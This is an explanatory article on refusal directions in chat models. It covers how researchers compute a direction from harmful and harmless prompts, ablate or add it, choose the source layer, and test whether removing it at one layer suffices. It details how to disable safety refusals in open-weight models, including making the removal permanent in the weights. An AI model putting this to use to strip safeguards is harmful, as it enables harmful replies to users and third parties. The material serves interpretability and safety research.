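# Refusal and the single layer: how researchers locate the signal that makes a language model refuse, and what its depth says about where safety is stored

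## What is a refusal direction?

Chat models learn to predict ordinary text in pretraining, then learn to follow instructions and decline harmful requests in post-training. A refusal direction is a pattern in such a model's internal numbers that refusal depends on. Removing the pattern makes the model refuse less, and adding more of it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in each of the 13 open chat models they tested, and many later studies of where refusal is located in a model start from their definitions.

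### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write a reply, it picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Between input and output, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) states that this list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

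The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a fixed starting value for that token, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and it is the only part of the model that moves information from one token to another. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on:

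x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running vector is the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. The equations leave out some rescaling steps. Researchers in this field usually use "activation" to mean the value of the residual stream at a given layer and token.

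Because the stream is a sum, whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite. The vector's individual entries need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. So researchers look for meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of entries, and measure how far an activation extends along a given direction.

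### The template between the message and the reply

Software wraps each user message in a chat template before a chat model receives it. The template puts a marker before the message to open the user's turn, and a few tokens after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. Researchers usually measure refusal at these last tokens, just before the reply begins.

Researchers measure activations at the template tokens because these are the same for every request, so any difference between two prompts at those positions must have come from the message itself, through attention. Arditi and colleagues record activations at all of them. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, use the token immediately before the reply for part of their analysis and treat it as the model's decision state. For models that reason in text before answering, *Beyond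 a Single Direction* (2026) uses either the end of the instruction or the end of the reasoning.

The template may also affect the model's behavior, not just the measurement. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that safety decisions in many aligned models rely heavily on information from the template region. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's message with the last token of the template. In a post of the same title, they report that activations at the message's last token cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the template's last token cluster by whether the model then refuses. They also report that deleting the template tokens after the message sharply reduces refusal. Deleting them also gives the model a kind of input that post-training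 never prepared it for, so this last result is only suggestive.

### Computing, removing and adding a direction

The standard recipe for finding a direction is the difference in means. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group at one layer and one token position, and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

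The length of r is the distance between the two averages. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 with the same direction. The layer that supplied the activations is called the direction's source layer. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate, so Llama-3 8B, with 32 layers and five template tokens after the message, has 160 candidates.

The prompts are grouped by what they ask for, not by whether the model refuses them, so r captures every average difference between the two groups, including topic and wording. Some researchers therefore group prompts by what the model did. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, subtract the average over prompts the model answered from the average over prompts it refused. The effect of this choice seems to vary. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that the directions for harmful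 requests and for the decision to refuse largely coincide in five models, with cosine similarities between 0.69 and 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Once they have a direction, researchers can take it out. Directional ablation subtracts from an activation its component along r̂:

x' = x − r̂(r̂·x)

Here r̂·x is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. For an activation with three entries, x = (2, 1, 0), and the direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the component of x along r̂ is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2.0. Ablation subtracts 2.0 times r̂, which is (1.2, 1.6, 0), and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0). The new vector's component along r̂ is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Ablation leaves everything at right angles to r̂ unchanged, which in a real model is all but one of several thousand dimensions.

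Arditi and colleagues take a direction from one source layer and remove it at every token position in every layer, after both the attention block and the MLP block. The layers where researchers change activations are called the intervention layers. They can include layers other than the source layer, and they don't have to include the source layer at all.

Activation addition goes the other way. It adds the vector to the activations:

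x' = x + r

Suppose the two averages in the small example are 3 units apart, so that r = 3r̂ = (1.8, 2.4, 0). Adding r to x gives (3.8, 3.4, 0), and the component along r̂ rises from 2.0 to 5.0. Arditi and colleagues add r only at the source layer, again at all token positions, which moves the activations of a harmless prompt toward the harmful average. Other researchers multiply r̂ by a number they choose to make the shift larger or smaller.

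Ablation removes whatever component each activation has along r̂, leaving zero, while addition shifts every activation by the same amount, so the two operations are not exact opposites. Harmless activations can have a nonzero average component along r̂, so ablation does not exactly turn a harmful prompt's activation into a typical harmless one.

### Who can make these measurements

All of this requires white-box access, the ability to read and change a model's weights and internal activations. The company that developed the model has this access, as does anyone who has downloaded the weights. People who use a hosted model through a website or a paid interface can only send and receive text, so they can't reach the residual stream.

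The published evidence therefore comes mostly from open models, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to proprietary or much larger ones. They also show that a one-time change to the weights is mathematically equivalent to ablating the direction while the model runs, so anyone who has the weights can make the removal permanent and share the altered model. In an undated comment on the researchers' announcement, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a supervisor of the project says about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have names that advertise an adaptation of the technique.

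### Scoring refusal

To say that an intervention reduced refusal, researchers need a way to count refusals, and the three usual ways can disagree.

Matching phrases takes less computation than other ways of scoring a finished reply. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This method misses refusals that use other wording. It can also count a helpful answer as a refusal because of a caveat, a weakness that *PL-Guard* (2026) describes.

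A second approach uses a classifier, a separate model that judges whether the content of a reply is harmful. It catches replies that open with an apology and then give harmful help anyway, which phrase matching would count as refusals. However, it does not distinguish refusals from other harmless replies. In one example from Arditi and colleagues, an altered Llama-3 70B model was asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat. It agreed to help, then explained that the Earth is round. The classifier correctly marked the reply as safe, and the phrase matcher correctly found no refusal. A drop in refusals with no rise in harmful content can therefore mean that the model has become polite, confused or incoherent. For the same reason, *Behavior Beyond Text* screens for garbled text first and does not interpret refusal rates where a quarter or more of the output is garbled.

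Classifiers can also judge refusal itself. Joad and colleagues score their results this way, as do Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, who use a small language model fine-tuned on human judgments of refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses three labels, full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and counts a partial refusal as half. In its validation check, the labels differed from a human annotator's only twice, both times over whether a refusal was partial or full, and a yes-or-no score would not have shown these differences.

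The third measure needs no reply at all. A given model tends to begin its refusals in the same few ways, so Arditi and colleagues list the tokens that usually open them (for Llama and Gemma models, just the token "I") and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to these as its first word. Call the total P. The refusal log-odds are then

log( P / (1 − P) )

A P of 0.5 gives 0, a P of 0.95 gives about 2.9, and a P of 0.999 gives about 6.9. The logarithm spreads out values near 0 or near 1 that would otherwise look alike. For Llama-3 8B, *SDialog* (2025) reports that "I" has a probability of 0.95 as the first token on harmful requests, while the most likely first token on harmless ones, "Here", has a probability of only 0.26.

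Computing this number takes one pass through the model, while a full reply takes hundreds, so it is practical to repeat the test at every layer, which is called a layer sweep. But the list of tokens is handmade, as *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) notes, and a first token is weak evidence about a whole reply. The Llama model's flat-Earth reply began "I'm happy to help!", and its first token counts as a refusal on the Llama list. In the refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traces, "sorry" is the third token, and the word that expresses the refusal, such as "cannot", is the seventh.

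The probability that a model will open with a refusal phrase is an imperfect predictor of whether it will refuse. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability of the opening "I can't" in a small Llama model. About 88% of refusals began that way, but the probability predicted refusal with an AUROC of only 0.764. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher value than a randomly chosen answered one, so the measure puts roughly one such pair in four in the wrong order.

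The measure can also depend heavily on the prompt's format. When Epifantsev and colleagues posed hazardous questions as multiple choice, the probability of "I" fell below 0.01 in Llama-3.1 8B, even on questions that the model mostly refused when they were open-ended. The low probability was accurate for the multiple-choice format, since the model did answer with a letter, but it would have been badly wrong as a prediction of how the model responds to the same question without the options.

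It makes sense to search for a refusal direction with a measure that takes little compute, then report results with a better one. *From Latents to Wires* (2026), for example, scores candidate directions by next-token probabilities and uses a language model to judge the final replies.

### Predicting refusal and causing it

A direction can predict refusal very well without helping to cause it. A probe (a statistical classifier trained on activations) will use any difference that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, including superficial cues of wording, as *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* describes an example from Zou and colleagues (2023), whose harmfulness directions classified prompts with high accuracy. Appending strings of text designed to defeat refusal changed the refusal rate but hardly changed that accuracy, so the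 directions tracked the content of the prompt rather than whether the model would refuse.

Accuracy does not even show which directions have more influence. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe refitted on the same activations before a rescaling step was just as accurate but had half the causal effect. A direction fitted to the model's own decisions may also have little influence. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a direction fitted to the contrast between refusing and complying predicted the outcome only weakly, and adding it to the activations restored almost no refusal.

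Researchers can test a candidate direction by intervening on it. If ablating the direction stops refusals, the model's refusals depended on it. If adding it makes the model refuse harmless prompts, the direction is enough to cause refusals. Arditi and colleagues require both results before they call a direction a refusal direction. Almost any large disturbance will change what a model writes, so these results mean little without a comparison. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) tests both interventions against random directions of matched size, and *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) also removes directions for sentiment and formality, to check that the effect is specific to the direction being tested.

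Passing these tests does not settle what a direction represents or what role it normally plays in refusal. Arditi and colleagues name the direction only for what it does, and allow that it may represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person would recognise. Joad and colleagues, who find different directions for different kinds of refusal, say that their interventions test whether a direction is relevant but do not establish that the model normally uses it to refuse. A direction with a strong effect may also lie well downstream of the decision. The one in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* controls whether a reply opens as a refusal, but according to the paper, it marks where the model writes out a commitment computed by circuitry further upstream.

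## How is the layer chosen?

Arditi and colleagues start with one candidate direction for each combination of layer and template token. They test each candidate on prompts not used to compute it, discard those that fail any of three conditions, and keep the remaining one that lowers refusal most. Choosing the direction also determines the source layer.

### Scoring a candidate

The search uses refusal log-odds, so the model doesn't have to generate full replies. The bypass score is the average refusal log-odds on harmful prompts while the candidate is ablated, and lower is better. A low score isn't enough on its own, because a model that produces nonsense doesn't open with "I cannot" either.

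A second score guards against that kind of damage. Arditi and colleagues run harmless prompts with and without the ablation and compare the two sets of next-token probabilities, p and q, by their KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

KL = Σ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) ), summed over all tokens t

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If a model opens its harmless replies with "Here" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time, and ablation swaps those figures, the divergence is 0.08. A candidate's divergence must stay below 0.1, which allows some change in phrasing but not much more.

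In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran the search on Llama 3.1 8B and gave examples of candidates it rejected. Ablating the selected direction cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2% and barely changed the model's accuracy on two question-answering tests. Ablating a rejected candidate from layer 3 left 55% of refusals in place and lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 52.4% to 32.8%. Ablating another, from about the same depth as the selected direction but a different token position, removed no refusals, so the token position matters as well as the layer.

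The induction score is the average refusal log-odds on harmless prompts when the candidate is added at its own source layer. It must be above 0, the point at which a refusal opening becomes more likely than not. Without this test, the search could select a candidate that refusal requires but that can't cause refusal.

As a last condition, Arditi and colleagues reject every candidate direction from the final fifth of the model's layers. A direction that close to the output may do little more than make the model write the word "I" at the start of a refusal. Ablating it would give an excellent bypass score by blocking that word, without changing whatever led the model to refuse.

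Three invented candidates, all from permitted layers, show how the conditions combine:

| Candidate | Refusal log-odds on harmful prompts, direction ablated | Refusal log-odds on harmless prompts, direction added | KL divergence on harmless prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9.0 | 3.0 | 0.40 | Rejected: too much disturbance |
| B | −7.5 | −1.5 | 0.03 | Rejected: does not induce refusal |
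| C | −6.0 | 2.5 | 0.05 | Chosen |

Candidate A removes refusal most effectively, but it changes the model's behavior on harmless prompts too much. Rejecting it sacrifices little because refusals are rare either way. At log-odds of −9, about one reply in 8,000 opens with a refusal, and at −6, about one in 400 does.

Researchers ablate each candidate direction at every layer, regardless of which layer it came from, so the bypass score only compares directions. It doesn't show which layers the direction has to be removed from, or whether removing it at one layer would be enough.

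### Thirteen models

The 13 chat models have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and belong to five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Arditi and colleagues computed the candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then used another 32 of each to choose among those directions. They dropped harmful validation prompts that the model was not already likely to refuse, and harmless ones that it was already likely to refuse. The search took about an hour for the largest models.

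They then tested each selected direction on 100 new harmful prompts and 100 new harmless ones. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and produced unsafe replies across the 13 models. In Llama-3 8B, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of replies that a classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction increased refusals of harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

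The results for the Llama 2 models depend on the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction and measured how many of 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set each model carried out. With the default system prompt, the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 models complied with 23%, 7% and 4% of requests. Without it, they complied with 80%, 61% and 63%. Three Qwen models complied with 75% to 84% with or without it.

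Llama 2 seems to respond more strongly than Qwen to system prompts in general. Its default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, and Qwen's doesn't, but when Arditi and colleagues gave Llama 2's prompt to the altered Qwen 7B and 14B, compliance fell by only 4 and 6 points. Across 12 system prompt settings, compliance averaged 30% in Llama 2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23 points, and 77% in Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 6. Ablation removes the direction from every layer and every token, so some other mechanism must have kept Llama 2 from complying under its system prompt. The search could not have found that mechanism because it used no system prompts.

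Arditi and colleagues ran their capability tests on models whose weights they had edited to remove the direction permanently. On five standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, accuracy fell by less than 1% on average. The largest drop was Qwen 7B's, from 48.1% to 41.8% on grade-school mathematics problems. Scores on a sixth test, TruthfulQA, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and popular misconceptions, and a good answer often has to challenge the question. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited one offered possible motives. So the direction has some influence on disagreement as well as on outright refusal.

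### The chosen layers

The 13 winners came from relative depths between 26% and 78%, with a median of 56%. The table gives their scores as Arditi and colleagues report them, rounded:

| Model | Relative depth of source layer | Bypass score | Induction score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 26% | −4.6 | 5.2 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3 70B | 31% | −7.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3 8B | 38% | −9.7 | 7.7 | 0.06 |
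| Llama-2 7B | 44% | −5.3 | 5.9 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 7B | 50% | −12.2 | 6.9 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 7B | 53% | −5.4 | 1.1 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2B | 56% | −14.4 | 6.7 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 14B | 58% | −5.1 | 1.6 | 0.01 |
| Yi 34B | 62% | −11.1 | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 63% | −4.4 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| Yi 6B | 63% | −6.7 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2 13B | 65% | −4.4 | 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 72B | 78% | −4.2 | 1.9 | 0.03 |

The depth of the selected layer varies widely even within a family. In the Llama 2 models, it is 44%, 65% and 26% of the way through the network, in order of increasing model size, which shows no trend. Depth differs somewhat between families. The four shallowest selected layers are all in Llama models, while those in the Qwen and Yi models are all past the halfway point. The Qwen and Yi models were trained to refuse by fine-tuning on examples, and the Gemma and Llama models by preference optimization,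 which trains on comparisons between replies. The training method might affect depth, but five families are too few to separate its effect from that of other differences between them.

If the search picked at random from the permitted layers, the median depth would be about 40%. Ten of the 13 chosen layers are deeper than that, so the search tends to choose layers in the middle of the model or somewhat later. This doesn't show that refusal is located there, because the tests influence which depths can be chosen.

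### How the tests shape the result

Excluding the last fifth of the layers is the most obvious influence on which layer is chosen. No layer in that range could be selected, so the table can't show that late layers matter less. Qwen 72B's selected layer was the second-to-last one the rule allowed, and a wider search might have selected a later one.

The reason for excluding layers beyond 80% depth is sound, but 80% is a round number, and the refusal direction seems to reflect wording earlier than that. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) examines features in Gemma 2 9B, which are recurring patterns in the model's activations. At 21% depth, the features with the most weight in one part of the refusal direction concern the content of requests, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. At 74%, which is within the range Arditi and colleagues allow, they concern apologies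 and safety warnings.

First-token scoring also favors layers near the output, because a score based on the reply's first word rewards any signal close to that word, whether or not it has much to do with the decision to refuse. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, found a version of this problem in Llama 3.1 70B. Their score compares activations at the first token of the reply. For candidates from four of the five template positions, it peaked at a relative depth of roughly 31% to 44%. For candidates from the last position, next to the reply, it rose sharply beyond that depth. They regard these late candidates as false positives that briefly alter the activations near the output without changing refusal, and they filter them out. Arditi and colleagues have no such filter, and nine of the 13 candidates they selected come from the last template token.

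The researchers have one piece of evidence that ablation does more than block the words of a refusal. They asked the altered Llama-3 8B to repeat a standard refusal sentence, and it did. But the chosen layer in that model was at 38% depth, where the concern about merely blocking words is weakest. They report no such check for Qwen 72B, whose chosen layer was at 78%.

The induction test may instead favor earlier layers, because a vector added at a late layer has few layers left to act through. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a layer sweep in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. The sweep used harmful requests, written in Indian languages, that the model had previously answered. Adding a harmfulness direction restored refusal in 87% of cases at layer 5 and 93% at layer 8, but in only 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Adding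 a random vector of the same size at layer 10 restored refusal in about 13%.

The 13 selected directions fit this pattern loosely. All six from a depth of 58% or more have induction scores below 3, while five of the seven shallower ones score above 5. But most of the deep ones come from Qwen and Yi models, so model family could explain the difference. If depth is the cause, the search is biased against late layers even within the range it allows.

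### Near-ties and narrow margins

Reporting only the selected layer for each model also makes the choice look more definite than it is. Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so neighboring layers tend to give similar directions, and the choice between them can depend on a tiny difference in bypass score.

Siu and colleagues checked the original search by rerunning it on eight models, mostly newer ones, and comparing it with a selection rule that does not use output tokens. Their rule ablates a candidate direction on harmful prompts and measures how closely the activations then resemble those of harmless prompts. It also adds the direction on harmless prompts and measures how closely the activations then resemble those of harmful ones. The original search found a valid direction in seven of the eight models. The two rules chose the same layer in four of these and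 adjacent layers in the other three. They chose different token positions in three of the seven.

So the choice of layer doesn't depend much on reading the first word of the reply, at least when the intervention stays the same. The choice also seems fairly repeatable. For the two models both teams studied, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B, the rerun used larger sets of prompts and selected the same layer and token position as Arditi and colleagues had. But both rules exclude the last fifth of layers, so their agreement is no evidence about what happens there.

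Some of the chosen candidates barely passed the filters. Llama-3 70B's induction score was 0.126, which corresponds to a 53% chance of a refusal opening, and it was averaged over at most 32 prompts. With slightly different prompts, this candidate could have failed and the search would have moved to another layer or position. Weak induction may be common in large models. Siu and colleagues found that ablation easily removed refusals in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, but that it was harder to make these models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B and Llama-2 13B had KL divergences of 0.091 and 0.092, just under the cutoff of 0.1. Wang and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.2, which could let different candidates through.

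Changing the intervention can move the best layer much further. Siu and colleagues also tried a variant of ablation that acts at a single layer and sets the component along the direction to its average on harmless prompts, rather than to zero as in ordinary ablation. With the same first-token scoring, Llama 3.1 70B's best source layer moved from a relative depth of 31% to 51%, and Qwen2.5 72B's from 63% to 71%. In the four smaller models with a result for both methods, it moved by at most one layer. For large models, then, naming the best layer means little without specifying the intervention.

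The search can also fail. In Gemma 2 27B, no candidate met the original conditions, and the alternative rule chose a direction from the first layer that had almost no effect on behavior. With the single-layer variant, a direction from the middle of the model did work, so the standard search had missed a usable direction.

Some later researchers use a simpler search. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025), for example, considers only the last template token, on the grounds that refusal is first expressed there. It then takes the layer whose direction gives the lowest refusal score when ablated. This saves computation but excludes directions from earlier tokens, such as those in the two Llama 3 models, which came from the fifth token from the end.

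### Does the layer change with the language?

To test whether the best layer depends on how a model handles English wording, Wang and colleagues translated the prompts into 13 other languages and swept the layers again, using a separate list of refusal tokens for each language (such as "Ich" for German). Ablating a direction computed from prompts in just one language (German, Chinese or Thai) raised compliance with harmful requests to around 90% or more in nearly every language, across three models.

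They then measured, at every layer, the cosine similarity between the direction chosen in one language and the difference in means in other languages. Similarity peaked at a relative depth of about 38% in Llama 3.1 8B, 54% to 68% in Qwen2.5 7B, and 45% to 55% in Gemma 2 9B, close to the layers where the search had found the directions. The layer therefore stays roughly the same across languages within a model, but still differs between models.

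Directions measured at the same layer tend to resemble each other, which explains some of the agreement and makes this comparison weaker evidence than it appears. The success of ablation across languages is more convincing, because a direction chosen for one language also worked in the others.

Models refuse less reliably in some languages, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to a weaker signal at the usual layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct clusters at that layer in German than in English, with separation scores of 0.22 and 0.50 out of a maximum of 1. But cluster separation can't be the whole explanation, because Yoruba scores 0.32, higher than German, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

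*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses a different measurement that also supports the idea of a weaker signal. For each model, it uses the single layer where removing a direction computed from widely used languages reduces refusal most. At that layer, harmful prompts in less widely used languages are still distinguishable from harmless ones, but their activations extend less far along the direction. Adding more of the direction can restore refusal, and the amount needed varies with how well resourced the language is.

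The strongest evidence that the layer varies comes from languages in which the model hardly ever refuses. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the multilingual test on one model, Qwen2.5 14B, with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The chosen layer was the same for English and Belarusian, at a relative depth of 63%. The Bashkir directions were most similar to the English ones at depths of about 73% to 83%, and the Tajik directions at about 42% to 52%. Ivanova concludes that the model encodes a refusal-related signal at a different depth in these two languages.

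That conclusion seems too strong. The model complied with 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik before any intervention. Ablating a refusal direction should raise compliance, but ablating the Bashkir direction on Bashkir prompts lowered it to 72%, and ablating the Tajik direction on Tajik prompts had no effect. These vectors may mostly reflect topic and wording, in which case the depth at which they resemble the English direction is weak evidence about refusal. Ablating the English direction, taken from the usual layer, raised compliance to 98% in Bashkir and 99% in Tajik, so most of the model's few refusals in those languages still depended on it.

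## Is it enough to change one layer?

In many chat models, removing a direction measured at one layer is enough to switch off refusal. Arditi and colleagues measured each direction at one layer but removed it at every layer and every token position. Their main 2024 experiments therefore did not test whether changing one layer switches off refusal, although people often restate the finding that way.

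Researchers sometimes confuse the two claims too. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2024 method among those that intervene at a single point in the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues did add the direction at a single point, but they did not remove it that way.

Refusal could depend on a single direction without depending on a single layer, and the reverse is also possible. The refusal signal might point the same way throughout a model, with many layers adding to it. One measurement would then give a good direction, but researchers might have to remove it at many layers. Alternatively, the signal might point a different way at each layer. Removing layer 15's direction at layer 15 might then stop refusal, while removing that direction at layer 10 or 20 would do nothing.

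### Adding once, removing everywhere

A vector that researchers add at one layer stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. Removing the direction at one layer deletes only what earlier layers have written along it, and later layers can write it again because all the other information about the request is still in the stream.

In a hypothetical model, the layers up to 14 contribute 6 units along the refusal direction, and layers 15, 16 and 17 contribute 2 units each, for a total of 12. Removing the direction after layer 14 deletes the first 6 units, but the next three layers can bring the total back to 6. Removing it after each of layers 14 to 17 leaves a total of 0. But if layers 15 to 17 contribute only in response to what earlier layers wrote along the direction, a single removal after layer 14 would prevent their contributions too, and the total would stay at 0. How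 many layers researchers need to change therefore depends on how much the later contributions rely on the earlier ones.

*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) follows the 2024 pattern of adding a refusal vector at one layer and removing its direction at every layer, as does *Risk and Refusal* (October 2026). Removing the direction everywhere keeps the model from ever representing it, so researchers can attribute any change in behavior to its loss. But the experiments can't show which of the removals mattered.

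### A few layers in the middle

One of the 2024 researchers later looked for the layers that mattered in Qwen 1.8B, which has 24 layers. The researcher removed the direction from a starting layer through the last layer, measured refusal, and repeated the test for every starting layer. Starting anywhere up to about layer 14 gave much the same result, so removing the direction from earlier layers added little. Starting after about layer 17 hardly reduced refusal. Removing the direction at just layers 14 to 17 was about as effective as removing it everywhere.

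Those four layers lie between 58% and 71% of the way through the model and include layer 15, the direction's source layer. The pattern fits the model using the signal within a short stretch of layers. By the end of that stretch, the attention and MLP blocks have written their results into the residual stream along other directions, so removing the original direction no longer undoes them.

Another experimenter reproduced this only in part. In models from the Qwen and Qwen2.5 families, removing the direction at one to three layers had a minimal effect, and it took seven or more layers to match the effect of removing it at every layer. Both reports come from an informal online discussion. In both, a run of middle layers was enough, but the number of layers needed differed.

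Placement might explain some of the disagreement, because the second experimenter always centered the run of layers on the source layer. In Qwen 1.8B, three layers centered on layer 15 would miss layer 17, while seven would cover all of layers 14 to 17. The two setups may also have differed in other ways, since the same experimenter failed to make the models refuse harmless requests by adding the direction, which Arditi and colleagues had managed in four Qwen models.

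### Removing the direction at a single layer

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, worked with a single layer from the start. In ten models, they edited the activations of all tokens at the output of one layer near the middle:

x' = x − r̂(r̂·x) + r̂(r̂·m) + αr

Here m is the average activation on harmless prompts, and α is a number the researchers choose. The first two terms are ordinary directional ablation. The third restores the amount of the direction typical of harmless prompts, so α = 0 sets the component to its average on harmless prompts and α = 1 sets it to its average on harmful ones.

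Marshall and colleagues point out that no information can bypass an edit like this. Earlier layers pass information to later ones only through the residual stream, and the edit covers the whole stream at that depth. Later layers can therefore recover the direction only by computing it again from whatever else is in the stream.

The edit gave close control over refusal in Llama 3 8B, but in some of the other models no method fully controlled it. Editing a poorly chosen layer either had no effect or made the model write nonsense. The researchers found a workable layer by reading the outputs.

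In 2026 experiments, Siu and colleagues measured how well plain removal works at one layer. They took a direction from each layer, removed it at the input to that same layer, and had the model write full replies to 512 harmful prompts. A classifier judged whether each reply was harmful. For the best layer, which was near the middle in all four models, they also tried removing its direction from the output of every earlier block instead. The table gives the share of prompts that drew a harmful reply. Siu and colleagues use the single-layer results only as a baseline for other percentages, so the figures in the first column are approximate and calculated from those percentages.

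| Model | Direction removed at one layer's input | Direction removed from all earlier blocks' outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 83% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 95% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 85% | 94% |

Neither intervention directly edits the layers after the chosen one. Those layers could still write the direction again, but either they didn't or it made little difference. So in these four models, removing the direction at one layer is enough to get harmful answers to most requests. The figures may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same prompts, but with 512 prompts the bias is probably small. Mistral is a partial exception, because removing the direction throughout the earlier layers worked noticeably better there. This suggests that those layers also use the direction in ways that affect refusal.

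"Changing one layer" in these experiments means changing the activations that pass through it, which has a different effect from editing its weights. If researchers edited only layer 14's weights, that layer would stop adding to the direction, but whatever layers 1 to 13 had added would remain. To remove the direction at one depth by editing weights, they have to edit the earlier layers too. Siu and colleagues edited every earlier layer this way, which lowered Phi-4 Mini's scores by 22 points on a test of general knowledge and 28 points on a test of grade-school mathematics. The other three models lost less than 2 points on either test.

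The effect of changing a single layer depends on its depth, and the right depth may vary with the kind of request. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports tests at three depths in Gemma 2 9B. Removing the part of the refusal direction associated with harmful requests had almost no effect 21% of the way through the model, but a clear effect at 48% and 74%. Removing a second part, associated with a different category of prompts, had a moderate effect that was roughly the same at all three depths.

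A layer sweep like the one Siu and colleagues ran is also hard to interpret, because the layer that supplies the direction and the layer where it is removed change together. If removal at layer 5 fails, the cause may be the direction found there or the choice to remove it at that layer. To tell which, researchers would have to remove one fixed direction at each layer in turn, then repeat the test with directions from other layers.

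### One layer and all layers in the same model

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) give the clearest comparison for a single fixed direction. They took a refusal direction from layer 15 of Qwen2.5 7B and tested it on 64 harmful prompts that they had not used to find it. With no intervention, the mean refusal log-odds were 4.943. Removing the direction at layer 15 alone, at every token of the prompt, lowered them to −4.064. Removing it at all layers lowered them to −12.642.

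Converted to probabilities of opening with a refusal, these are about 99%, 2% and 1 in 300,000. Removal at layer 15 achieves only about half the drop in log-odds that removal everywhere does, but nearly all of the drop in probability, since there is little room left to fall below 2%. The log-odds show that the other layers still carry some refusal signal. The probabilities are more useful for judging how often the model will refuse, though the replies themselves are better still.

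The conversion also assumes that the average describes a typical prompt. Suppose two prompts have log-odds of −10 and 2. Their average is −4, which converts to a 2% chance of refusal, but the response to the second prompt still has an 88% chance of opening with a refusal.

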